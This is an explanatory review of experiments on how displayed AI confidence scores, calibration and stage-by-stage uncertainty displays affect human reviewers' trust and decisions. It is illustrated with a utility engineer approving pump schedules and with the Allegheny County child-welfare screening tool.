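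Workers who didn't see the confidence score chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw it chose the AI's answer much more often when the score was above 80%. The same happened when workers had to choose whether to let the AI decide without seeing its answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call this trust calibration, meaning that people trust the AI more when it is more reliable.

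But the score did not make the final answers more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the score was high, most workers already agreed with the AI, so trusting it more changed few answers. When the score was low, the workers were even less accurate than the AI, so distrusting it did not help. A low score is useful to a reviewer who has, or can get, information the AI lacks.

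Some workers did have the person's marital status and knew that the AI lacked it. This made no significant difference to their trust or to the effect of the score. However, each of the eight conditions had only nine workers, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues found little benefit from displayed probabilities. In a study of visual puzzles with 100 participants, people were right 24.6% of the time without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% with it. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences between the types of AI support were not statistically significant. In another study, 80 people answered questions from a law-school admission test and were right 47.0% of the time when they saw probabilities and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. The AI was right on 60% of these questions, so both groups would have scored higher by always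 copying its answer.

The puzzle study also shows that the same probabilities can work better when used to choose between the AI's answer and the person's than when only displayed. Accepting the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and keeping the person's answer otherwise, would have raised the probability group's accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test on new participants.

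### Does calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities in two experiments. In one, 150 online workers each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Workers in both experiments learned the outcome after each case.

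Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the probabilities. The original probabilities were already fairly good, and a correction of a few percentage points may be too small to change a rating on a five-point scale. The result therefore does not show that calibration is unimportant.

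The researchers also tested a correction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If p is the displayed probability, the perceived probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

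Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. People would then perceive a displayed 0.9 as 0.79 and a displayed 0.1 as 0.17. To make people perceive 0.8, a designer would have to display about 0.91. The researchers used an approximate formula that gives 0.94.

People's ratings followed the corrected probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments. Their stated trust in the system did not change significantly.

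People can follow a score more closely without making better decisions. The correction also spreads the displayed numbers further apart, which can strengthen a correlation regardless of how people perceive probability. A control group saw similar numbers but random outcomes, and their ratings followed the numbers less closely. The numbers alone therefore don't explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show that prospect theory explains it.

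The corrected score is also deliberately miscalibrated. An engineer who kept records would find that schedules scored 0.94 were right only 80% of the time.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out quickly when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants then said whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after each of 50 trials.

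| Type of score | When the AI was usually right | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that has the same form as Platt scaling. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the participant's belief that the AI is right, then

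$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Participants adjusted b and w after each outcome. At first, they treated a score of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, those who saw overconfident scores had lowered b from 0.62 to −1.9, so they treated a score of 50% as about a 13% chance. These participants had learned roughly the correction that a designer would fit to recorded outcomes.

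Participants found reversed scores much harder to use. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Many people seem unable to accept that higher confidence could be a bad sign.

The task was unusually easy to learn from. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that a perfect observer could have been 97% accurate, and everyone got immediate feedback. If the utility's engineer reviews one proposal a night, seeing 50 outcomes would take at least seven weeks. It would take longer if they reject some, because a rejected schedule never runs. If the utility then replaces a stage of the pipeline, the engineer may have to start again.

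### How AI confidence changes people's own

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. An engineer who sees a score of 0.9 before reading the schedule may judge the schedule safer than they otherwise would. Asking for the engineer's opinion before showing the score prevents this for tonight's proposal, but scores from earlier nights may still influence that opinion.

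*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such an effect in 270 online participants who did a version of the census task. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. They gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also about 80%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time.

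While participants worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's narrowed by about 0.4 standard deviations, and about 70% of that change remained when they worked alone again. Feedback on the outcome of each case weakened the effect. Among participants who received it, the gap in the last part was no longer significantly different from the gap at the start.

Moving towards the AI's confidence made many people's own confidence less accurate. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so the shift made them more overconfident. At the start, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. During the work with the AI, the correlation was 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

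When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated confidence tended to reject more of its correct advice and make worse final decisions. They were also slightly less likely to follow its wrong advice. This pattern is consistent with overconfidence, which makes people stick to their own answers.

No group did all three parts without an AI, so practice could explain some of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began with more confidence than the AI became less confident. But people with unusually high or low values often move towards the middle when measured again, even without an AI.

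If the effect is real, it matters for any workplace that relies on the reviewer as an independent check. An engineer whose confidence has moved closer to the assistant's may add less to the decision than the utility expects.

### Experienced players and several AI advisers

Experienced people may rely on other clues more than on confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. Teams decided whether to let an AI answer some questions without their approval, and on other questions they saw the AIs' suggestions before giving a final answer.

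In the first part, teams could mute an AI they didn't trust. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and teams gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained them. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost points.

In the other part, teams gave an answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Confidence scores accounted for only 2.2%, and decisions based on them were right 52.3% of the time.

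The players had good reason to ignore the scores, because different people had built the AIs and the AIs' scores were not comparable. On a question about the periodic table, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%.

Even so, the teams used the AIs well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the relevant cases, and failed to adopt a right suggestion (under-reliance) in 3.9%. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance was much worse, and teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time.

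Gor and colleagues showed players explanations and scores together and did not vary them separately, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much a well-calibrated score would have helped. Skilled people can still work well with AI while paying little attention to its stated confidence, as these players did.

### Is a calibrated score the best one to show?

If people don't take probabilities at face value, a designer might get better decisions by showing a different number. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, in which participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

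The researchers used data from 246 people to model how advice changes answers. They then looked for the confidence display that would make people's final answers as good as possible. If s is the original confidence in the recommended answer and s′ is the displayed confidence, the formula is

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \alpha\log\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta$$

For example, if α and β are both 1, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80. This formula again has the same form as Platt scaling, but the designer chooses α and β to improve people's decisions, whether or not the result is calibrated.

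The best version of the displayed score overstated the AI's confidence. In new experiments with 50 US participants per task, people who saw this version changed their answers more often and were more accurate on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with UK participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. The overall improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

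The main reason may be that the advice was more accurate than the participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for participants working alone. Almost anything that made them follow the advice more would therefore have helped.

Suppose an engineer and an AI assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the engineer follows the assistant on 50 of them. An inflated confidence score raises that number to 80 without helping the engineer tell good advice from bad.

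| Who is right when they disagree | Right decisions when following half the advice | Right decisions when following 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on 60 questions, engineer on 40 | 50 | 56 |
| Assistant on 40 questions, engineer on 60 | 50 | 44 |

Overstating the assistant's confidence helps only if the assistant is right more often than the user when they disagree. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they gave no feedback on individual answers, so participants had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people who get feedback would learn to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues also say that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use.

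#### Matching the score to the reviewer's confidence

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez argue that a score calibrated in the usual sense can prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions, because of how the score relates to that person's own confidence.

Suppose the assistant's score and the engineer's own confidence are each either 0.6 or 0.8, and the four combinations are equally common.

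| Assistant's score | Engineer's confidence | True chance that the schedule is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both systems' scores are calibrated. For example, schedules that the assistant scores at 0.8 are right 90% of the time in one row and 70% in the other, which averages 80%. But a schedule is less likely to be right when both scores are 0.8 than when only one is. This could happen if both systems give their highest scores to routine schedules from an out-of-date manual.

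If the utility wants to approve only schedules with at least a 0.8 chance of being right, the engineer should approve the middle two rows and reject the last. But the engineer would then be treating higher confidence as a reason for doubt, which the theory assumes a rational person never does. Under that assumption, an engineer who approves either middle row will also approve the last.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem by the largest drop in the chance of being right when neither kind of confidence falls. With a for the AI's confidence, h for the human's, and Y equal to 1 when the result is right, the maximum alignment error is

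$$\max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \bigl[P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\bigr]$$

The difference here is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it is zero, the score is aligned with the person's confidence, and the person can trust higher confidence more and still make the best decisions.

Their remedy is multicalibration, which in this case means recalibrating the score separately for each level of the engineer's confidence. When the engineer's confidence is 0.8, the display would change a score of 0.6 to 0.9, and a score of 0.8 to 0.7. The new scores are still calibrated, and a higher one now always means a better chance. But the engineer has to state their confidence before seeing the score, and the utility needs enough past cases at each level.

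#### A test with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. About 400 people played in four groups, and another 302 provided data for realigning the scores.

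The AI was calibrated by design, so the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards tended to mislead players in the same direction as the AI's error. In the two better-aligned groups, the cards were either unbiased or misleading in the opposite direction.

When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than players in the poorly aligned group. Ordinary calibration does not explain this, because measured ECE was lower in the poorly aligned group (0.036) than in the other two (0.055 and 0.090).

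But these groups also saw different evidence, so a fairer test of the display is to compare the poorly aligned group with the fourth group, which saw cards with the same bias but got realigned scores. Realignment cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guesses were good and weak when they were poor. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect more precise realignment to have a larger effect, but they have not yet tested this.

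The theory also doesn't explain most of the 15-point difference. A rational player's best possible accuracy was almost the same in every group. A simpler explanation is that an AI helps more when its mistakes differ from the player's.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make it easier to learn how best to combine the two kinds of confidence. Data from two studies of people suggest that assuming perfect alignment can speed up learning even when the real alignment is weaker.

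Vodrahalli and colleagues show that a calibrated score is not always the best one to display, but inflating the score is a poor policy for professionals who keep track of outcomes. Realignment is easier to justify because it doesn't distort the score, though its measured benefit is small so far. A calibrated score is the sensible default for the utility, which could also start recording the engineer's own confidence to check whether it aligns with the score.

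### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best evidence from real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers 11,802 reports from before and after the change.

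For each child in a report, one model estimated the risk of removal from the home and another the risk of a further report. The screener saw a combined score, which was the highest of all these scores. This is like showing an engineer only the weakest stage signal. If any child scored at least 18 for removal, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

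The tool changed which reports screeners investigated. They investigated 71% of cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

A software fault then created a natural experiment. Some data reached the models incorrectly, often as zeros, so some displayed scores were wrong. Most errors were small, but screeners responded differently to many of the wrong scores.

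- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.
- When the investigations in this range were complete, the county offered services in more than half of the cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.
- Screeners investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

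Scores that were too high had less effect on screeners' decisions, except near the top of the scale. There, screeners were less likely to investigate cases whose correct score was lower than the one shown.

The screeners had the details of the call and could look up the county's records, where the correct information was often still available, so they did not have to notice that a score was wrong. They also had experience of making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both factors helped, but could not test this because they were analysing past decisions. They also ask whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

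The utility should preserve the engineer's other sources of information. If the assistant misreads the pump's capacity, the engineer needs a source beyond the schedule and the score, such as the manual, to catch the error and reject the schedule despite a high score.

### Numbers, words and colours

None of these studies compared showing the same score as a number, as a phrase such as "fairly confident" and as a coloured band. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose the wording "times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but did not test other wordings. Vodrahalli and colleagues marked the AI's confidence as a point on a sliding scale. Li and colleagues note that confidence expressed in words might affect people differently from a percentage.

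The mandatory label in Allegheny County worked somewhat like a red band at the top of the scale, but it came with a number and a rule about supervisors, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. Bands also discard information. If green begins at 0.7, an engineer sees the same colour for 0.71 and 0.99, but different colours for 0.69 and 0.71.

### From online workers to professional reviewers

Most of these results come from lay people doing simple tasks with a single AI prediction. The table shows two other features that affect how well the results apply to the engineer.

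| Study | People | Evidence besides the score | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | 72 online workers | Facts about a person | Yes |
| Nizri and colleagues, rain | 150 online workers | None | Yes |
| Nizri and colleagues, loans | 175 online workers | Loan details | Yes |
| Li and Steyvers | 200 online participants | None that helped | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 270 online participants | Facts about a person | For half of them |
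| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Online participants | The picture, text or personal data | No |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | About 400 online players | Some of the cards | Yes |
| Gor and colleagues | 23 experienced trivia players | Their own knowledge and the AIs' explanations | Yes |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners | The call and county records | Not immediately |

The explanation for the census task result should also apply to professional reviewers, because it doesn't depend on who the reviewers are. A score improves decisions only if it leads people to rely on their own judgement when that judgement is better than the AI's. Professionals are more likely than online workers to outperform the AI on some cases, so a calibrated score may help them more.

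Overstated confidence is less likely to help professionals, because its success depended on the advice being better than the participants' own judgment. Professionals also may not learn as quickly as the participants did when outcomes arrive late or not at all. It is unclear whether their confidence would drift towards an AI's. Years of experience might protect them, but they may also see thousands of scores, while the participants saw only 40.

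The AI was also wrong often in these experiments, from about 10% of the time in the painting task to 50% in the dot task. The results therefore provide little evidence about a reviewer who sees one bad proposal a month and may stop looking for bad proposals.

The utility could run its own experiment by hiding the score on randomly chosen nights and comparing the engineer's decisions with and without it. If the score raises the share of right decisions from 80% to 85%, the utility would need about 900 proposals with the score and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. At one proposal a night, that would take about five years.

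## Showing uncertainty stage by stage

An engineer who sees only a combined score of 0.73 can't tell which stage to check. Designers can show more detail in several ways, which the table applies to tonight's proposal.

| Display | What the engineer might see tonight |
|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.73 |
| Stage profile | Retrieval 0.9, groundedness 0.9, simulation 0.8, drafting: no signal |
| Score plus weakest stage | 0.73, weakest stage: simulation |
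| Veto | On hold, because simulation is below its minimum of 0.85 |
| Claim-level links | Nine claims linked to passages, and one with no support |
| Disagreement flag | The draft predicts a lowest pressure of 30 psi, but the simulator predicts 24 |
| Rejected alternatives | A schedule that starts the pump at midnight, and why the assistant rejected it |

### Profiles, weakest stages and vetoes

A stage profile shows the signals separately. An early example comes from IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson scored each candidate answer in many ways and combined the scores into one confidence score. Its engineers could also view an "evidence profile", which grouped the separate scores by kind of evidence, such as time, place and source reliability.

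The numbers in a profile look comparable even when they aren't. The utility could show a track record beside each one. For example, it could show that the real pressure stayed within limits on 40 of the last 50 nights with a simulation signal near 0.8. The profile should also have a blank entry for drafting, so the engineer knows nobody has measured that stage.

A profile can appear while the pipeline is still running. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score at the last step comes too late, because the next step needs an estimate of how reliable the earlier steps are before it builds on them. If retrieval looks weak, the engineer could supply the right manual before the assistant drafts anything.

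Naming the weakest stage takes less space than a full profile, but the lowest signal may not be the best one to name. Suppose the utility's signals average 0.97 for retrieval, 0.90 for groundedness and 0.82 for simulation. The weights in its fitted model are 4, 2 and 5, so the effects of tonight's signals on the log-odds, compared with an average night, are

$$4 \times (0.90 - 0.97) = -0.28, \quad 2 \times (0.90 - 0.90) = 0, \quad 5 \times (0.80 - 0.82) = -0.10$$

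Simulation has the lowest signal, but retrieval is the main reason tonight's score is below average. Retrieval may still not be at fault, because a weight in a fitted model can also reflect problems that tend to occur at other stages.

A veto puts a proposal on hold if any stage falls below its minimum. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting the minimum is difficult, using a pipeline for car software. Language-model agents write requirements, design components and create tests. The system links each requirement to the items that belong with it, but only if the model's confidence in the link reaches a minimum. The table gives averages over five sets of software documents.

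| Minimum confidence | Links that were right | Right links that the system found | Links left for a person to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 89% | 63 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 82% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 34% | 0 |

Raising the minimum from 0.7 to 0.9 removed almost all the wrong links but also more than half of the right ones. Essam and colleagues preferred 0.7, but they chose it using the same five sets, so it might work less well on new documents.

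### Links to evidence and flags for disagreement

Claim-level links show the engineer which claim failed the groundedness check. If the unsupported claim is that the pump can restart after 15 minutes, the engineer should look up the limit before approving the schedule. The other nine claims passed the check but could still be false. Each links to the manual page that supports it, where the engineer might notice that the manual is ten years old.

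Disagreement flags instead compare two assessments of the same thing. In the car-software pipeline, one agent rates its confidence in a link when it writes the requirement. Another agent later rates the link after considering all the requirements together. If the ratings differ by more than 0.5, for example 0.9 and 0.3, the system creates a conflict record for an engineer to resolve. Essam and colleagues set this limit by judgement and did not test other values or study how engineers respond to the flags.

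Tonight's 0.9 for retrieval and 0.8 for simulation measure different things, so the difference between them is not a disagreement in this sense. To look for a disagreement, the utility would need two estimates of the same quantity, such as the lowest pressure. Even if the two estimates agreed, that would not prove them correct, since both may rely on the same manual.

### Passing on the rejected alternatives

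A score of 0.8 for a schedule warns the next stage that the schedule may be wrong, but gives it nothing to use instead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, developed a method that also passes on the alternatives. An early stage sends a list of candidate answers, a weight for each, and numbers from the language model's internal state that describe how the evidence relates to each candidate. When new evidence arrives, a small trained model updates the weights. In simplified notation,

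$$w_i \propto \bigl[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\, p_i\bigr]\, e^{\rho_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is candidate i's earlier weight, $p_i$ is its probability based on the new evidence, and α sets how much the new evidence counts. The adjustment $\rho_i$ depends on both the internal numbers and the new evidence.

Suppose the assistant gives schedule A a weight of 0.8 and schedule B a weight of 0.2, and a new gauge reading gives them support values of 0.3 and 0.7. If α is 0.5, with no further adjustment, the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so A still has the higher weight. If the internal numbers show that the case for A depended on an assumption that the gauge reading contradicts, $\rho$ might be 0.5 for B and 0 for A. The weights then become about 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, so B has the higher weight.

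Shi and colleagues recorded a similar reversal on a statistics question with four options. The first stage gave 92% to option D and 5% to option B, the right answer. B rose to 77% after another stage supplied a worked solution, and to 87% after a check of that solution.

They also tested what happens when a stage passes on less information. The table shows how many of a small language model's final answers were right.

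| Type of question | Questions | Right before new evidence | Passing on probabilities only | Passing on a short text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, about a passage | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| Yes or no, with several reasoning steps | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| Mathematics | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| Open-ended, using several documents | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

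The full method did best on all four sets, although the differences in mathematics were tiny. The text summary's result is the most relevant to a human reviewer, because a person can't read a model's internal numbers. The summary did nearly as well as the full method and much better than probabilities alone on three of the sets. It described the evidence available to the first stage, so the engineer would probably benefit from seeing the evidence behind a rejected schedule as well as the schedule.

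Shi and colleagues tested only automated stages, so we don't know how much people would gain. The method also can't recover an answer that was never on the list. If the assistant considered only schedules for the wrong pump, every alternative the engineer saw would be wrong.

### A probability for each possible fault

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that a separate controller keep track of the uncertainty in a system of AI agents. The agents don't have to report probabilities. The controller treats each output as evidence and learns from past cases how strongly that kind of output supports each possible explanation. It then updates its belief in each explanation h using a form of Bayes' rule:

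$$\text{new belief in } h \;\propto\; \text{old belief in } h \times P(\text{output} \mid h)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α can reduce the influence of an agent that is unreliable or repeats what another agent has already contributed.

One of their examples is a computer outage that might be due to a memory leak, a timing error or a change in outside software. The utility could use the same approach for faults in its pipeline. Suppose the utility estimates from its records a 70% chance that the schedule is right, 10% that the assistant used the wrong manual and 20% that the simulation is wrong, and that only one of these can be true. Now suppose the retrieval signal is unusually low, which is four times as likely with the wrong manual as in either other case.

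| Explanation | Before | After, with α = 1 | After, with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule is right | 70% | 54% | 64% |
| The manual is wrong | 10% | 31% | 18% |
| The simulation is wrong | 20% | 15% | 18% |

Setting α to 0.5 assumes that the low signal is only twice as likely with the wrong manual as with the right one. The first row is the combined score, and the other two show where the fault might be. These rows answer the engineer's question more directly than a stage profile does, because a low signal is only indirect evidence of a fault.

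Papamarkou and colleagues would normally hide these calculations from users and give them simple controls, such as a confidence threshold, but they also write that a system can present the evidence and a breakdown of the uncertainties and costs behind a decision. Their paper argues from examples and does not test a finished system. To use the method, the utility would need past cases in which someone had identified the stage at fault, and those are harder to collect than records of whether the schedule worked.

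### What happens when people see the details

Three experiments from 2026 tested displays that show where an AI's output might be wrong or what evidence supports it. In one, the display improved people's work. In another, it made them more cautious but didn't change how much they edited. In the third, it had no measurable effect on their reliance on the AI or their confidence.

#### Marking doubtful boxes in images

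*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the positive result. An AI detector drew boxes around objects in photographs taken from cars, and 120 participants corrected the boxes. A detector can be confident that an object is a cyclist but put the box in the wrong place, so its confidence in the label is a poor measure of how accurately it placed the box. Half the interface designs therefore coloured the border of each box from blue (certain position) to red (uncertain position), while the other half had no such cue.

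The researchers measured quality as overlap with their own carefully drawn boxes, dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered together.

| | Average overlap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86.9% | |
| People without cues | 88.3% | 26.7 seconds |
| People with cues | 89.0% | 24.8 seconds |

The gain of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it is half the 1.4 points that people added without cues. The effect size was d = 0.4, meaning the group averages differed by 0.4 standard deviations.

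The evidence for the gain is moderate. The headline p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed analysis that allowed for differences between participants gave 0.030. After the researchers also adjusted for the quality of the detector's original boxes, the gain fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.136). On the medium and difficult images, it remained significant after this adjustment (p = 0.040). The time saving was less certain (two-tailed p = 0.086).

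The clearest result was that the cues changed which boxes people edited. Without them, people were less likely to edit a box when the detector was uncertain about its position. The cues made people more likely to edit these boxes and less likely to edit ones the detector was certain about. This shift was useful here because the detector's certain boxes were usually well placed.

#### Linking claims to evidence

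*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested claim-level links with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The PaperTrail tool splits a language model's answers and the source papers into separate claims, then shows which claims in an answer have support, which have none, and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Participants edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the source passage.

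| Measure | Citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail, but the differences in similarity and confidence were not significant. People became more sceptical of the AI without changing more of its text.

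Time pressure is a likely reason. The guideline was 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants said they lacked time. Some also complained about slow responses or a crowded screen. The researchers excluded another 12 people, some because they had rushed or because the software ran too slowly to use properly.

The measure of reliance is also crude, because someone who checks every claim and finds no errors will leave the draft unchanged, just like someone who checks nothing. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people tell right claims from wrong ones.

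Claim-level links also depend on the software finding the claims. In a test on biomedical abstracts, PaperTrail's method recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, and 62% on another dataset. The second figure may be too low because a language model wrote that dataset's reference claims. If the software misses a claim in tonight's draft, the engineer sees neither a link nor a warning for it.

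A simpler option is to highlight doubtful words or passages in the text. In their review of earlier research, Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that highlighting helped people catch errors in one laboratory study. In another, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but such measures often took extra time and did not reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

#### Explaining the doubt in words

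*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better use of an AI's output when it explains its uncertainty. In the study, 208 online participants judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, and for each claim they could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also read why the AI was uncertain, for example because the documents conflicted, and another read an explanation of the verdict.

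| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. They also did not change people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the AI. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory or confusing.

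People who received explanations opened less of the evidence, probably because the explanations summarized it. That saved effort without making their decisions noticeably worse, but it could be risky if an explanation is wrong. Sun (2026) includes this experiment in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its output.

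Putting the evidence on the same page seems to have encouraged people to read it. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. The tasks were different, so placement may not explain the whole gap. Still, the utility could easily show the relevant manual page beside the schedule.

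### The costs of showing more

An extra minute of reading per item is trivial for an engineer with one proposal a night, but it adds an hour and twenty minutes for a journal editor with 80 verdicts. Extra detail can save time if it directs people to the right place, as the coloured boxes may have done. However, a box with a red border takes almost no time to understand, while a stage profile takes longer because the reader has to know what each signal measures.

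A profile can also replace one calibrated number with several uncalibrated ones. An engineer who sees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 may average them and conclude that the schedule has an 87% chance of being right, when the chance is 73% according to the utility's records.

Showing the fitted score beside the profile solves that problem but creates a risk of double counting. The score of 0.73 already reflects the simulation signal, so an engineer who sees the signal of 0.8 and lowers their estimate to 0.65 has counted the same doubt twice. They should adjust the score only for information the model didn't have, such as what they saw on a recent visit to the pump house.

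The most serious cost is that a profile can draw attention away from stages that show no sign of trouble. Suppose the engineer has ten minutes to check a schedule. Without a profile, they divide the time evenly and find half of all faults, whichever stage they are in. With a profile, they concentrate on the stage with a low signal, so they find 80% of the faults there but only 20% of those elsewhere. If f is the share of faults that occur at a stage with a low signal, the share they find is

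$$0.8f + 0.2(1 - f)$$

If f is 0.7, the engineer finds 62% of the faults, which is better than 50%. If f is 0.3, they find only 38%, so the profile does harm. The two displays are equally good when f is 0.5. The coloured boxes helped because the detector's uncertainty predicted its errors well. A groundedness signal would predict faults poorly if most of them came from out-of-date manuals.

### An experiment to compare the displays

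None of these three experiments compared a stage profile with a combined score. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues compared a cue with no cue, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared two ways of showing sources, and Warren and colleagues added explanations to a percentage that everyone saw.

A direct test would randomly assign engineers to see the fitted score, the stage profile or both. All three groups would review the same proposed schedules, with outcomes and any faults already known to the researchers, and either approve each one or choose a stage to repair. Some faults should occur at stages with low confidence signals and others at stages with high ones. The researchers should report results for the two kinds separately, because a gain on the first could hide a loss on the second. The proportion of each kind should also match real cases, since the profile's value depends on it.

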